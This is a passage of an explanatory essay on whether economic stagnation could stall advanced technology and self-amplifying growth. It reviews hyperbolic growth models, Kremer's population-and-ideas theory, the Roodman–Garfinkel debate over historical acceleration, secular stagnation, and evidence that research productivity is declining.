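# Whether Economic Stagnation Could Stall Advanced Technology and Self-Amplifying Growth

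## What self-amplifying growth and stagnation mean

Economic growth is a rise in what an economy produces. Growth is self-amplifying when its percentage rate rises as the economy grows or its technology advances, so that each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. Stagnation is a long stretch of slow growth or none. Many technology forecasters assume that someone will keep paying for research, so it matters to their forecasts whether stagnation could stall advanced technology and, with it, self-amplifying growth.

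Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) define the technology by the growth it would cause. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes world output grow by roughly 20–30% a year, about ten times the present pace. She gave it a probability of about 80% by 2100. Her colleague Tom Davidson pointed out in a 2021 report that strong economic reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would also be reasons to rule out transformative AI this century. He looked for such reasons, did not find them decisive, and concluded that stagnation and explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year, are both plausible.

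People in the AI industry often expect very fast economic growth soon. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites figures of 10–15% a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 30% and beyond from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and "economic doublings" in the 2030s from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. Moll and Imas, both economists, agree that AI capabilities are exploding, but they think 4–5% a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years, partly because double-digit growth also needs buyers for the output and firms willing to invest. On their view, the technology arrives without a growth explosion, so whether stagnation could stall the technology and whether it could stall the growth are separate questions.

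### The loop

The case for self-amplifying growth rests on a loop with four links:

1. Research improves technology.
2. Better technology raises output.
3. Higher output, and the profit that investors expect, supply funds.
4. Funds pay for more research.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Research may yield less than it used to. Economists model this with an ideas production function, an equation that relates the amount of new technology produced to research effort and existing knowledge. Technology may also improve without raising total output much. The World Economic Forum's *Does the US face a long period of slow growth?* summarises Barry Eichengreen's contrast between the steam engine, which for many years served mainly textiles and railways, and electricity, which changed many industries and households within decades. He puts the computers of the late twentieth century closer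 to steam, because they transformed finance, wholesale and retail trade, and computer manufacturing, but not much else.

Funding depends partly on expected output. Investors pay for research and equipment because they hope to profit, so they can invest well before output grows and pull out just as early. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that AI data centres could need investment worth 3.6% of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's total output) a year through 2032, with debt funding a growing share. Macroeconomists in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) name a collapse in AI spending as the likely cause of the next US recession, though their most common answer for its timing is 2029 or later.

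Finally, funds have to buy something that can do research. For most of history, this meant people. Davidson describes a loop in which ideas raised output, more output supported a larger population, and the larger population had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. Davidson argues that AI systems able to do the work of researchers would restore the loop and lead to explosive growth, because an economy with more output can build more of these systems.

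In the technological feedback loop, better technology makes further research more productive without first having to raise output and revenue in the wider economy, as it does in the economic feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips, which run better tools for designing chips. A slump affects the economic loop first, but it also affects the technological loop wherever research needs expensive inputs, such as computing power for AI experiments.

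### Compounding is not amplification

One rule covers the kinds of growth that matter here:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is output relative to its starting level, s is the initial growth rate, and B sets how strongly growth responds to size. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied the rule to world population in 1960. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a version of it to world output.

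With B = −1, the growth rate is inversely proportional to output, so the economy adds the same amount every year. With B = 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on output, so the economy grows by a fixed percentage each year, which is exponential growth. With any B above 0, the growth rate rises as output rises. This is hyperbolic growth and, taken literally, it means output reaches infinity at a finite date, after 1 / (s × B) years. For an economy that starts out growing at 2% a year, the waits are as follows.

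| Year | Output, B = 0 | Growth rate, B = 0 | Output, B = 1 | Growth rate, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2% | 1.00 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 2% | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2% | 2.00 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.23 | 2% | 5.00 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.46 | 2% | 10.00 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.66 | 2% | 50.00 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.72 | 2% | infinite | infinite |

The two economies are hard to tell apart for the first ten years, because ordinary booms and slumps would hide the gap, but they then diverge quickly. The exponential economy doubles every 35 years. The economy with B = 1 takes 25 years to double the first time, 12.5 the second and a little over six the third. Its growth rate passes Davidson's threshold of 30% in year 47, when output is 15 times its starting level, so a forecast of explosive growth does not depend on output ever becoming infinite. The size of B matters as well as its sign. At B = 0.1, output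 would take 500 years to become infinite, and for most practical purposes the economy would look exponential.

Von Foerster's group calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) remarks that they evidently chose the date as a joke. That date has now passed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. Roodman's own fit to world output has output becoming infinite around 2047, which he acknowledges would violate the laws of physics. He suggests that such a result can be read as showing where the system is heading, which may be an enormous but finite rise in output or a collapse after the system uses up something it needs.

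Steady growth of 2% a year belongs in the B = 0 columns because the growth rate doesn't rise as the economy gets larger, even though income multiplies about sevenfold in a century. According to Davidson, income per person in the leading economies has grown at roughly this pace since 1900, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2.07% a year for the world as a whole between 1950 and 2024.

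A feedback loop does not guarantee amplification. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. It defines an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Most technologies arguably take part in feedback loops, but if each pass through the loop adds a smaller percentage than the last, growth slows even though outputs still feed back into inputs.

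Steady growth is surprisingly hard to produce in theory. Roodman argues that when output can be used to increase every input to production, standard models almost never settle at a constant positive growth rate, and that economists get one by assuming it. Davidson similarly criticizes models that need some parameter to take one exact value, because growth heads for infinity if the value is slightly off in one direction and falls to zero if it is slightly off in the other.

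Doubling an economy's workers and machines roughly doubles its output, and if its technology also improves, output more than doubles. Roodman finds that, under plausible assumptions, this extra output can keep growth accelerating even as research gets harder and the returns to investment in technology fall.

Technology has no natural unit, so economists infer its progress from total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Its growth is what remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of the two inputs:

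productivity growth = output growth − a × capital growth − (1 − a) × labour growth

Here a is capital's share of income, which textbook examples often set at one third. If output and capital both grow by 3% and labour by 1%, total factor productivity grows by about 1.3%. Economists also call this the Solow residual, after Robert Solow. It includes whatever the measures of labour and capital miss. For example, factories that stand half idle in a slump can lower it even if technology has not got worse.

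### Three things called stagnation

The oldest meaning of stagnation is a shortage of demand. Alvin Hansen gave his presidential address to the American Economic Association, *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (Hansen, 1939), in 1938, after nearly a decade of depression. He described secular, or long-term, stagnation as "sick recoveries which die in their infancy and depressions which feed on themselves". He argued that an economy reaches full employment only when investment fills the gap between what it can produce and what consumers buy.

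In the nineteenth century, inventions, new territory and a growing population created opportunities for investment. By Hansen's rough estimate, population growth alone accounted for about 40% of new capital in western Europe in the later part of that century and about 60% in the United States. By the time Hansen wrote, the territory was settled, and the American population was growing by half as many people per decade as in the 1920s. That left technology, which Hansen wanted to advance faster. In the four-link loop, weak demand reduces the supply of funds, because firms that cannot sell what they already make expect little profit from research or new equipment.

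Hansen had used the phrase "secular stagnation" since 1934, and economists increasingly adopted it until about 1950, according to Backhouse and Boianovsky (2016), in *Secular stagnation*. By the end of the 1950s it had fallen out of favour. VoxEU's *A model of secular stagnation* treats his fears as unwarranted because the Second World War brought a huge rise in government spending. Hansen argued in 1957 that a much larger government had made the difference, so the boom did not prove that private investment would have been enough. This defence is reasonable, but it also makes his thesis hard to refute.

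Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the idea in a speech on 8 November 2013. In the published version, *Have we Entered an Age of Secular Stagnation?* (Summers, 2015), he offered it as a possible explanation for why economies lagged although financial markets had recovered. He noted that even the great expansion of credit before the 2007–2008 crisis had not overheated the economy, and he suspected that interest rates could not fall far enough to restore full employment. In another lecture, *Reflections on Secular Stagnation* (Summers, 2015), he called it the great macroeconomic challenge of the next 20 years in the industrial world.

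That schedule has not held. By 2023 Summers was guessing that the era would not return, while Olivier Blanchard published a piece titled "Secular Stagnation is Not Over". Maurice Obstfeld compares the two views. The American worry in 2026 is closer to the opposite. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes data-centre investment as pushing interest rates up, although weaker housing investment offsets this for now. Nearly half the business economists who answered NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) thought monetary policy was too stimulative.

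Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon use "stagnation" differently, to mean a slowdown in invention. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Cowen argued that the United States had picked its "low-hanging fruit", by which he meant free land, the rapid invention of 1880–1940 and the gains from educating bright children who would once have gone without schooling. According to *Debt Supercycle versus Secular Stagnation* (Rogoff, 2024), Gordon thinks inventions with a large economic effect are getting scarcer after 250 years of progress. This kind of stagnation would weaken the link from research to technology.

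Weak demand and weak invention can occur without each other. Backhouse and Boianovsky quote Gordon's figures for American productivity, which grew by 3.8% a year in 1937–1940, during the stagnation Hansen described, and by 0.8% a year in 2009–2014. Hansen did complain that great innovations were missing, but he meant new industries like the railway and the motor car, which require heavy investment. An idea that lets a factory produce more with less equipment raises productivity but doesn't create that need for investment.

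Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, has pointed out that secular stagnation concerns demand, but not everyone uses the term that way. Gordon writes of its "supply side", and Storm's *The Secular Stagnation of Productivity Growth* applies the term to productivity. It is better to reserve it for demand, if only because weak demand and slow productivity growth need different remedies. A government can fill a gap in spending, but spending does not by itself make discoveries easier.

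A population that shrinks or stops growing can slow growth through both demand and supply. Hansen worried about demand, since fewer new households need fewer new houses. Growth theorists worry about the supply of ideas. In semi-endogenous growth theory, research has diminishing returns, so steady growth needs steadily growing research effort, and a population that has stopped growing cannot supply more researchers forever. Davidson assigns about a 75% probability to models of this kind being the explanation of recent steady growth, and largely for that reason calls stagnation highly plausible. In this case, there is money for more research but there are too few people to hire with it. Machines that could do the research would remove that shortage.

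### Delay, a full stop, or no amplification at all

The mildest claim is that one of these troubles would delay a technology. In the B = 1 example, ten years without growth move the infinite date from year 50 to year 60, and halving s moves it to year 100. Both changes leave the loop intact and only delay the outcome.

To get a full stop, something has to pull the economy down as well as slow it. Roodman includes a term for this, to cover depreciation, and in simplified form the rule becomes:

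growth rate = s × Y^B − d

If s = 5%, d = 3% and B = 1, growth starts at 2% and speeds up. But if a disaster pushes output below 60% of its starting level, wear and tear exceeds renewal, and the economy shrinks faster as it gets smaller. A lasting fall in s to below 3% at the outset would have the same effect without a disaster. So anyone who argues that stagnation would stop the loop has to show that the damage would be very deep or lasting, and explain why no recovery or new source of funds would repair it. A stagnation trap, in which weak demand discourages innovation and weak innovation keeps demand low, could be one form of lasting damage.

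The remaining claim is that B was zero or less all along, so the loop never amplified itself. If so, a slump would still reduce output and might delay particular inventions, but ending it would only restore ordinary growth. The useful evidence on this claim is how the growth rate has changed over long periods as economies got larger, and how much more research each further improvement takes; recessions are poor evidence. Advanced technology is still possible if B is zero. Growth in the leading economies has stayed near 2% a year since 1900, and antibiotics and the computer were both developed in that time.

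## Whether past growth sped itself up

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) compiles population estimates going back a million years, the longest record that bears on the loop. It estimates that about 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1, 900 million in 1800 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Population grew by about 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, by 0.07% a year from AD 1 to 1600 and by about 2% a year in the 1960s. If these figures are right, the growth rate rose with population size over most of history, which in the terms of the last section means that B was above zero.

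### More people, more ideas

Kremer's explanation joins two old ideas: that technology limits how many people the land can feed, and that a larger population contains more inventors. Output depends on technology (A), people (p) and land (T):

Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

The amount of land does not change, so Kremer sets T to 1. Dividing by the number of people gives income per person:

y = A × p^(α−1)

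Since α is below 1, extra people lower income per person, and better technology raises it. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows whenever income is above some fixed level and shrinks whenever income is below it. In the simplest version population adjusts at once, so income never leaves that level and every improvement in technology turns into more people:

growth rate of p = growth rate of A / (1 − α)

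If land's share of output, 1 − α, is one third, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

The remaining step concerns invention. Each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, and an idea costs no more to produce if a million people use it than if ten do. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = g × p

Here g is research productivity per person. Combining the last two lines gives:

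growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

Population grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so B = 1. If technology improved at a constant pace regardless of population size, population would only grow exponentially.

None of this requires discoveries to stay easy. Kremer also uses a more general ideas production function, which he takes from the economist Charles Jones:

new technology per year = g × p^ψ × A^φ

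The exponent ψ measures how much extra people add to research, and φ how much existing technology helps or hinders it. The simple version sets both to 1. When φ is below 1, research has diminishing returns, because the same number of people produce a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances. The exponent for population growth becomes:

B = ψ − (1 − α) × (1 − φ)

With ψ = 1, φ = 0 and land's share at one third, B is still two thirds. Research gets harder, but each improvement also increases the number of people doing it, and the second effect is larger.

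Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods, comparing the population at the start of each period with its growth rate during that period. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. When he estimated the exponent B from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4. Three alternative sets of population estimates gave similar results, as did separate figures for Europe, China and India.

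He also considered whether technology's growth might have sped up because of earlier technological advances alone, without any contribution from population. To match the historical record, φ would have to be about 4. The doubling of technology in the decades after the Second World War would then have multiplied its growth rate by eight, but nothing close to that happened.

### Regions that the sea cut off

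At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Few if any ideas passed between these places until about 1500. If ideas come from people, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have ended up more advanced.

In 1500, the regions that had started with more people had more advanced technology. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, and then mainland Australia, whose people hunted and gathered. Tasmania came fourth, with no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited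 regions would have fallen into this order one time in 24, and all five one time in 120.

He also set the model's research productivity to match the Old World, then used the model to predict each region's population density in 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population, about 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
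| Americas | 38.43 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The prediction is about right for Australia and Tasmania but too low by a factor of six for the Americas. Five regions is also a small sample, and they differed in more than size; Kremer mentions land quality and the date of separation. But the ranking depends only on land areas and a rough idea of how people lived in 1500, so most doubts about ancient population figures don't affect it. It is good evidence that more people produce more ideas, though it can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly.

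Tasmanians once made bone tools but later lost the skill. Kremer notes that if societies can lose technology as well as gain it, a small or poor enough society may stop advancing or die out, as may have happened on Flinders Island. He thinks this matters little for the world as a whole.

Comparisons between modern countries are a poor substitute for comparisons between isolated regions, because ideas now cross borders. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology from other countries, whatever its population. In *Population and Economic Growth*, a 2025 survey, Goff points out that studies of single countries therefore miss the effect Kremer described. Goff reports that most comparisons between countries find that population either raises income per person or has no significant effect.

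### World output, with chance built in

Kremer's regressions treat a plague as an error confined to one period. But a plague that shrinks the population also reduces the number of inventors for centuries, and Roodman's model of world output carries the effects of such shocks into later periods. He dated the paper June 2020 and posted it on a preprint server in May 2026. Its data end in 2019.

Roodman takes population mostly from the same sources as Kremer. For income per person, he uses Angus Maddison's estimates from AD 1 onwards and assumes bare subsistence, $400 a year, in 10,000 BC. Inflation-adjusted world output rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. To fill gaps before 1500, he assumes income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling after the Black Death, when incomes in Europe probably rose.

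The model is:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The bracket is the growth rule from the previous section, with δ in place of −d. The term dW is a random shock at each instant, and σ sets its size. Because a shock changes Y, it also changes the growth that follows.

Roodman's preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BC, is B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In his simulations, which start from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. If the model is correct, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

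Other samples give values of B from 0.43 to 0.63. Adding the million-year record moves the median date to 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the figures after 1950 are spaced ten years apart or annual. With annual figures, 98% of simulated histories that start a million years ago never take off, whereas in the preferred version nearly all of those that start in 10,000 BC take off.

The 2047 date is hard to reconcile with present growth. Leaving out random shocks, an economy with B = 0.55 whose output would become infinite in 28 years should already be growing by about 6.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, the same exponent would put the infinite date near 2070.

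Roodman tested the model by refitting it to the data before each date and seeing where the next output figure fell among the forecasts. He reports in his post for Open Philanthropy that output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, and all four since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly, without such runs. The model forecasts too little growth for the nineteenth century and too much for recent decades, the periods with the best data.

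### Whether growth accelerated before industry

Growth would be much higher today than in antiquity whether it had sped itself up over a long period or had jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) argues that the evidence is not enough to tell which happened, but leans towards the single jump. It describes this jump as a phase transition, in which something removed a barrier to growth or started a new feedback loop, and the economy moved fairly quickly from slow growth to fast.

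Much of the ancient data is guesswork. As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who otherwise defends continuous acceleration, agreed in the comments that the early figures are weak. If the population estimate for AD 1 is off by a factor of 1.5, the apparent speed-up after that date could disappear.

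Garfinkel then took the data as given and looked for when acceleration becomes visible. He fitted the rule growth rate = a × P^b to population data since 10,000 BC, adding one figure at a time. The exponent b, which corresponds to B, was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, its plausible range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Giving longer periods more weight made b significantly positive for most of the record, but this depended mainly on one figure, for 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Without that figure, acceleration again became visible only around the Industrial Revolution.

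A regression over the whole of history will show acceleration even if the growth rate rose only once. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that does not grow until 1700 and then grows by a steady 2% a year. The fitted b is significantly above zero, although no feedback loop sped up growth. Kremer's close fit to the full record is therefore weaker evidence for such a loop than it looks.

As a separate check, researchers estimate past populations by counting human remains, charcoal and other deposits radiocarbon-dated to each period. In many regions the counts rise sharply within a few thousand years, apparently as intensive farming began, and then level off or fall. This looks more like separate bursts than a steady acceleration. But Garfinkel relied on published graphs and summary figures and did no statistical analysis of his own. He also put the chance that such data are useless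 for this purpose at about one in three.

He also reports that newer estimates of one key parameter may remove hyperbolic growth from Kremer's model, depending on the estimation method. The formula for B shows how easily this can happen. Roodman cites an estimate from American data equivalent to φ = −2.1, which means research gets harder much faster than in Kremer's examples. With that value, ψ = 1 and land's share at one third, B is −0.03. If land's share is instead one tenth, a value Kremer considers when he adds capital to the model, B is 0.69.

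Garfinkel is persuaded mainly by the work of economic historians, most of whom favour some kind of phase transition. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made negligible technological progress. Earlier Chinese growth came largely from new crops, land reclamation and better markets, and Kremer's model probably attributes too much of it to invention. Before coal, almost all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which limited what people could make or move. Barriers to growth can make an enormous difference even now. South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea for much of its history.

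Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any B above 0 sends output to infinity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism, which changes what his regressions imply. A range of −0.2 to 0.5 for B excludes Kremer's exponent but ends just below Roodman's. The early data are too noisy to show whether growth accelerated.

Roodman also defended Kremer for checking whether the errors in his regressions were independent, a check that a badly wrong curve would tend to fail. He wanted a theory of why growth would jump, with equations that produce the jumps, and thought the rival account mostly described them afterwards. He did not see culture and institutions as a problem for these models, because "technology" in them covers anything that gets more output from the same inputs. He did agree that it was quite plausible that growth accelerated in episodes, and that his own model's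 difficulty with 1820 suggested this.

Christiano objected that a series of separate growth rates fits the centuries after 1500 terribly, although it has more numbers to adjust and so ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries could follow almost any path. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised populations during that period, which makes it a bad guide to the underlying trend. Garfinkel seems right that, at least for the years before 1700, the figures are not enough to settle the question.

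### Growth in separate phases

The economist Robin Hanson had already modeled growth as a series of separate accelerations. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) treats world output as a combination of processes that each grow at a constant rate. A fast process that starts very small has no visible effect for a long time, but eventually it overtakes the rest of the economy and total growth speeds up. Hanson's preferred version in a 2000 revision had three phases.

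| Phase | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 |

Two phases of size x and y combine as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The higher a is, the sharper the switch from one phase to the next. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the start of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. His estimate for the start of industry is 0.09, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and industry in turn improved farming.

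Hanson's curve, made up of successive growth phases, missed the data by 1.7% on average. The best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, missed by 10%. The comparison favours Hanson's curve because it has more parameters to adjust. The economy grew more than a hundred times as fast in each phase as in the one before. Hanson infers that if the next change is similar, the economy could be doubling every one to three weeks within a century. In the abstract of a later version, he writes of days rather than weeks and says that the data suggest this only "weakly".

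Two or three transitions are not much to extrapolate from, and recent growth has been much slower than the figure for industry implies. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year. Hanson believed the economy was partway through a slow transition towards that rate, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000.

Growth in phases could still be self-amplifying. Hanson suggests that a faster phase may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy makes more attempts at finding one. Size would then raise the growth rate in steps. Garfinkel also doesn't think the phase view rules out another acceleration. He says that if growth has jumped twice, a forecaster with no other evidence should give better than even odds of at least one more jump.

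### When output stopped producing people

In Kremer's fuller model, the acceleration could end without a disaster. Population cannot grow infinitely fast, so as technology advances faster, births can't keep up and income per person begins to rise. At low incomes, extra income makes population grow faster, partly because fewer people die. At high incomes the effect reverses, because parents' time becomes more valuable and they invest more in educating each child. According to Roodman, women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20.

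In developed countries, this reversal is the break around 1880 that Davidson's Open Philanthropy report describes. Output could still fund more machines after that, but without a matching rise in population, machines and technology did not bring the increasing returns that acceleration needs.

Falling birth rates cannot be the whole explanation, though. World population more than tripled between 1900 and 1990. In Kremer's simple version, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, so its growth rate should have more than tripled too. Income per person in the leading economies instead kept growing by about 2% a year. To fit this, φ has to be below 1. If population then grows at a constant rate n, technology also settles at a constant rate:

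growth rate of A = ψ × n / (1 − φ)

On this reading, research always had diminishing returns, but while higher output still raised population growth, the number of potential inventors grew faster and faster, which offset those diminishing returns. Davidson reaches a similar view from a range of growth models. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if higher output had still raised population growth, and the fall in births would have ended the acceleration even if research had been getting harder much more slowly. He allows that a sharper drop in the returns to research may have ended it instead.

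American history fits this pattern less well. Population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person grew at a fairly steady rate of about 1.7% a year. If income growth depends on population growth, it should have slowed. One possible explanation is that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population.

World output kept accelerating for longer than income in the leading economies did. In the post *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the time of Christ: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend.

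Steady growth in the leading economies since 1900 does not settle the argument between Kremer and Garfinkel, because growth would be steady either if one link in a feedback loop had broken or if there had been a single transition to a faster but constant rate. It does show that rising output, better technology and more machines were not enough to make growth self-amplifying while people did the research and had fewer children as they grew richer.

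### What carries over to a future loop

Historical evidence moderately supports the claim that growth can speed up, despite diminishing returns to research, if output produces more of whatever does the research. Whether machines could replace people in that loop depends on the machines and can't be tested against any past period.

The fitted dates deserve very little weight because they change so much with the data used. When Roodman ended his data in 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031, or 2022 with a different set of historical estimates. Adding the next nineteen years of ordinary growth, up to 2019, moved the median from 2031 to 2047.

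The historical record is more useful for judging whether stagnation delays growth or stops it. World population was about 360 million in both 1200 and 1300, and 350 million in 1400, after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Over the next century it grew by 0.19% a year, about as fast as in the eleventh century. Two hundred years without growth delayed the rise in population but did not end it, perhaps because these disasters killed people without destroying most of what the survivors knew. A modern slump would leave researchers alive but take away their funding, so the medieval recovery is only weak evidence about how long the damage from such a slump would last.

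## Why more research has not produced faster growth

The number of scientists and engineers working in research and development (R&D) in the United States rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million by the late 1980s. Productivity growth did not rise over those years, and after the early 1970s it fell. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones used these numbers to argue that the leading theory of growth, which predicted that more research would produce faster growth, was wrong.

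The theory was Paul Romer's, from 1990. In Romer's model, each researcher adds the same percentage to technology however much people already know:

growth rate of A = c × R

Here A is technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. Five times as many researchers should therefore produce five times the growth rate. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) notes that Romer had considered whether discoveries would get harder as knowledge accumulated, but saw no sign of it in recent history.

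Jones added a term for diminishing returns to research:

growth rate of A = c × R × A^(−β)

If β is zero, this is Romer's model. The further β is above zero, the faster the returns to research diminish. Kremer's account of population uses a more general form of the same ideas production function, with 1 − φ in place of β.

For the growth rate to stay constant, research effort has to rise just fast enough to offset the last term:

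growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

Suppose the level of technology starts at 1 and grows by 1% a year at first. The table shows what happens over 70 years if research effort stays constant, and how much research it would take to keep growth at 1%.

| β | Technology after 70 years, constant research | Growth rate by then | Research needed by then for 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1% | no increase |
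| 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.9% | 1.15 times as much |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.6% | 2 times as much |
| 3.1 | 1.45 | 0.3% | 8.8 times as much |

Even in the last row, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly. It would take about 240 years to double with constant research, compared with 70 if research effort grew enough to keep the growth rate at 1%.

Research effort can grow faster than the population while a rising share of people go into research, but that share cannot rise forever. Once it stops rising, technology growth settles at the constant rate from the last section, which in this notation is population growth divided by β. With β at 3.1 and a population growing by 1% a year, technology would improve by about 0.3% a year. This dependence of long-run growth on population growth is the central result of semi-endogenous growth theory. In these models, if a government doubles the share of people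 doing research, growth speeds up for a time and then returns to its old rate, leaving technology about 25% better than it would have been.

Larger research budgets do not solve the problem if the money has to go to researchers' wages. If a country always spends 3% of its output on research, its research budget grows as fast as output. But if researchers' wages grow as fast as output per person, the number of researchers the country can hire grows only as fast as its population. The economic feedback loop can therefore keep funding research without accelerating growth.

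Charles Jones argued in a 2022 review, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, that the United States has grown faster than its long-run rate for more than 50 years because workers became better educated, more of the world's people went into research, and women and Black Americans entered professions that had largely excluded them. None of these changes can continue indefinitely, so Jones thinks growth could slow markedly unless something replaces them.

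### How much harder research has become

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured progress per researcher by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that higher pay would not count as more research.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured progress in the American economy as a whole by total factor productivity. It found that research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. That is a decline of about 5% a year, which halves the growth each researcher produces roughly every 14 years. Research productivity fell by a larger factor than research effort rose because total factor productivity growth had itself fallen by nearly half.

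Totals for a whole economy can mislead, since new industries might absorb researchers while old ones remain as productive as ever. The paper therefore also looked at particular technologies:

- **Computer chips.** The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's Law. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.
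- **Crops.** American yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Between 1969 and 2009, research effort rose by a factor of between 3 and more than 25, depending on the crop and on which research counts.
- **Medicine.** Research effort on new drugs rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, and the number of approvals per unit of research fell by a factor of about five. For cancer and heart disease, the paper compared the years of life saved with the number of clinical trials and publications. Here research productivity rose at first and fell only from about the mid-1980s.

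A follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, which the blog Nintil mentions, found the same decline among firms in Germany and China.

These figures also give an estimate of β. In the equation above, research productivity falls at β times the rate at which technology grows. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while transistor counts grew by about 35% a year, so β is about 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while technology grew by only about 1.6%, so β is about 3.1, which is equivalent to the φ = −2.1 that Roodman cites.

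The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold despite the low value of β for chips because the industry went through about 21 doublings in that time. At β = 0.2, each doubling requires only 15% more researchers than the last, which compounds to a factor of 18 over 21 doublings. In the economy as a whole, a single doubling of technology would require nearly nine times as much research.

The comparison depends on the measure used, because a chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as valuable. Measuring chips by the square root of their transistor count would double β without any change in the industry. A low β therefore shows that engineers can keep improving a chosen measure at reasonable cost, but not how much each improvement adds to output.

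Another economist, Benjamin Jones, has suggested that research gets harder partly because newcomers to a maturing field have more to learn before they can contribute. In an earlier study, he found that inventors' age at first invention and the size of their teams had both risen. Researchers' average productivity can also fall without discoveries getting harder. Fort and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu in which research expands by drawing in people less suited to it. That effect would be temporary, ending once the share of people in research stops rising.

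### Percentages or fixed amounts

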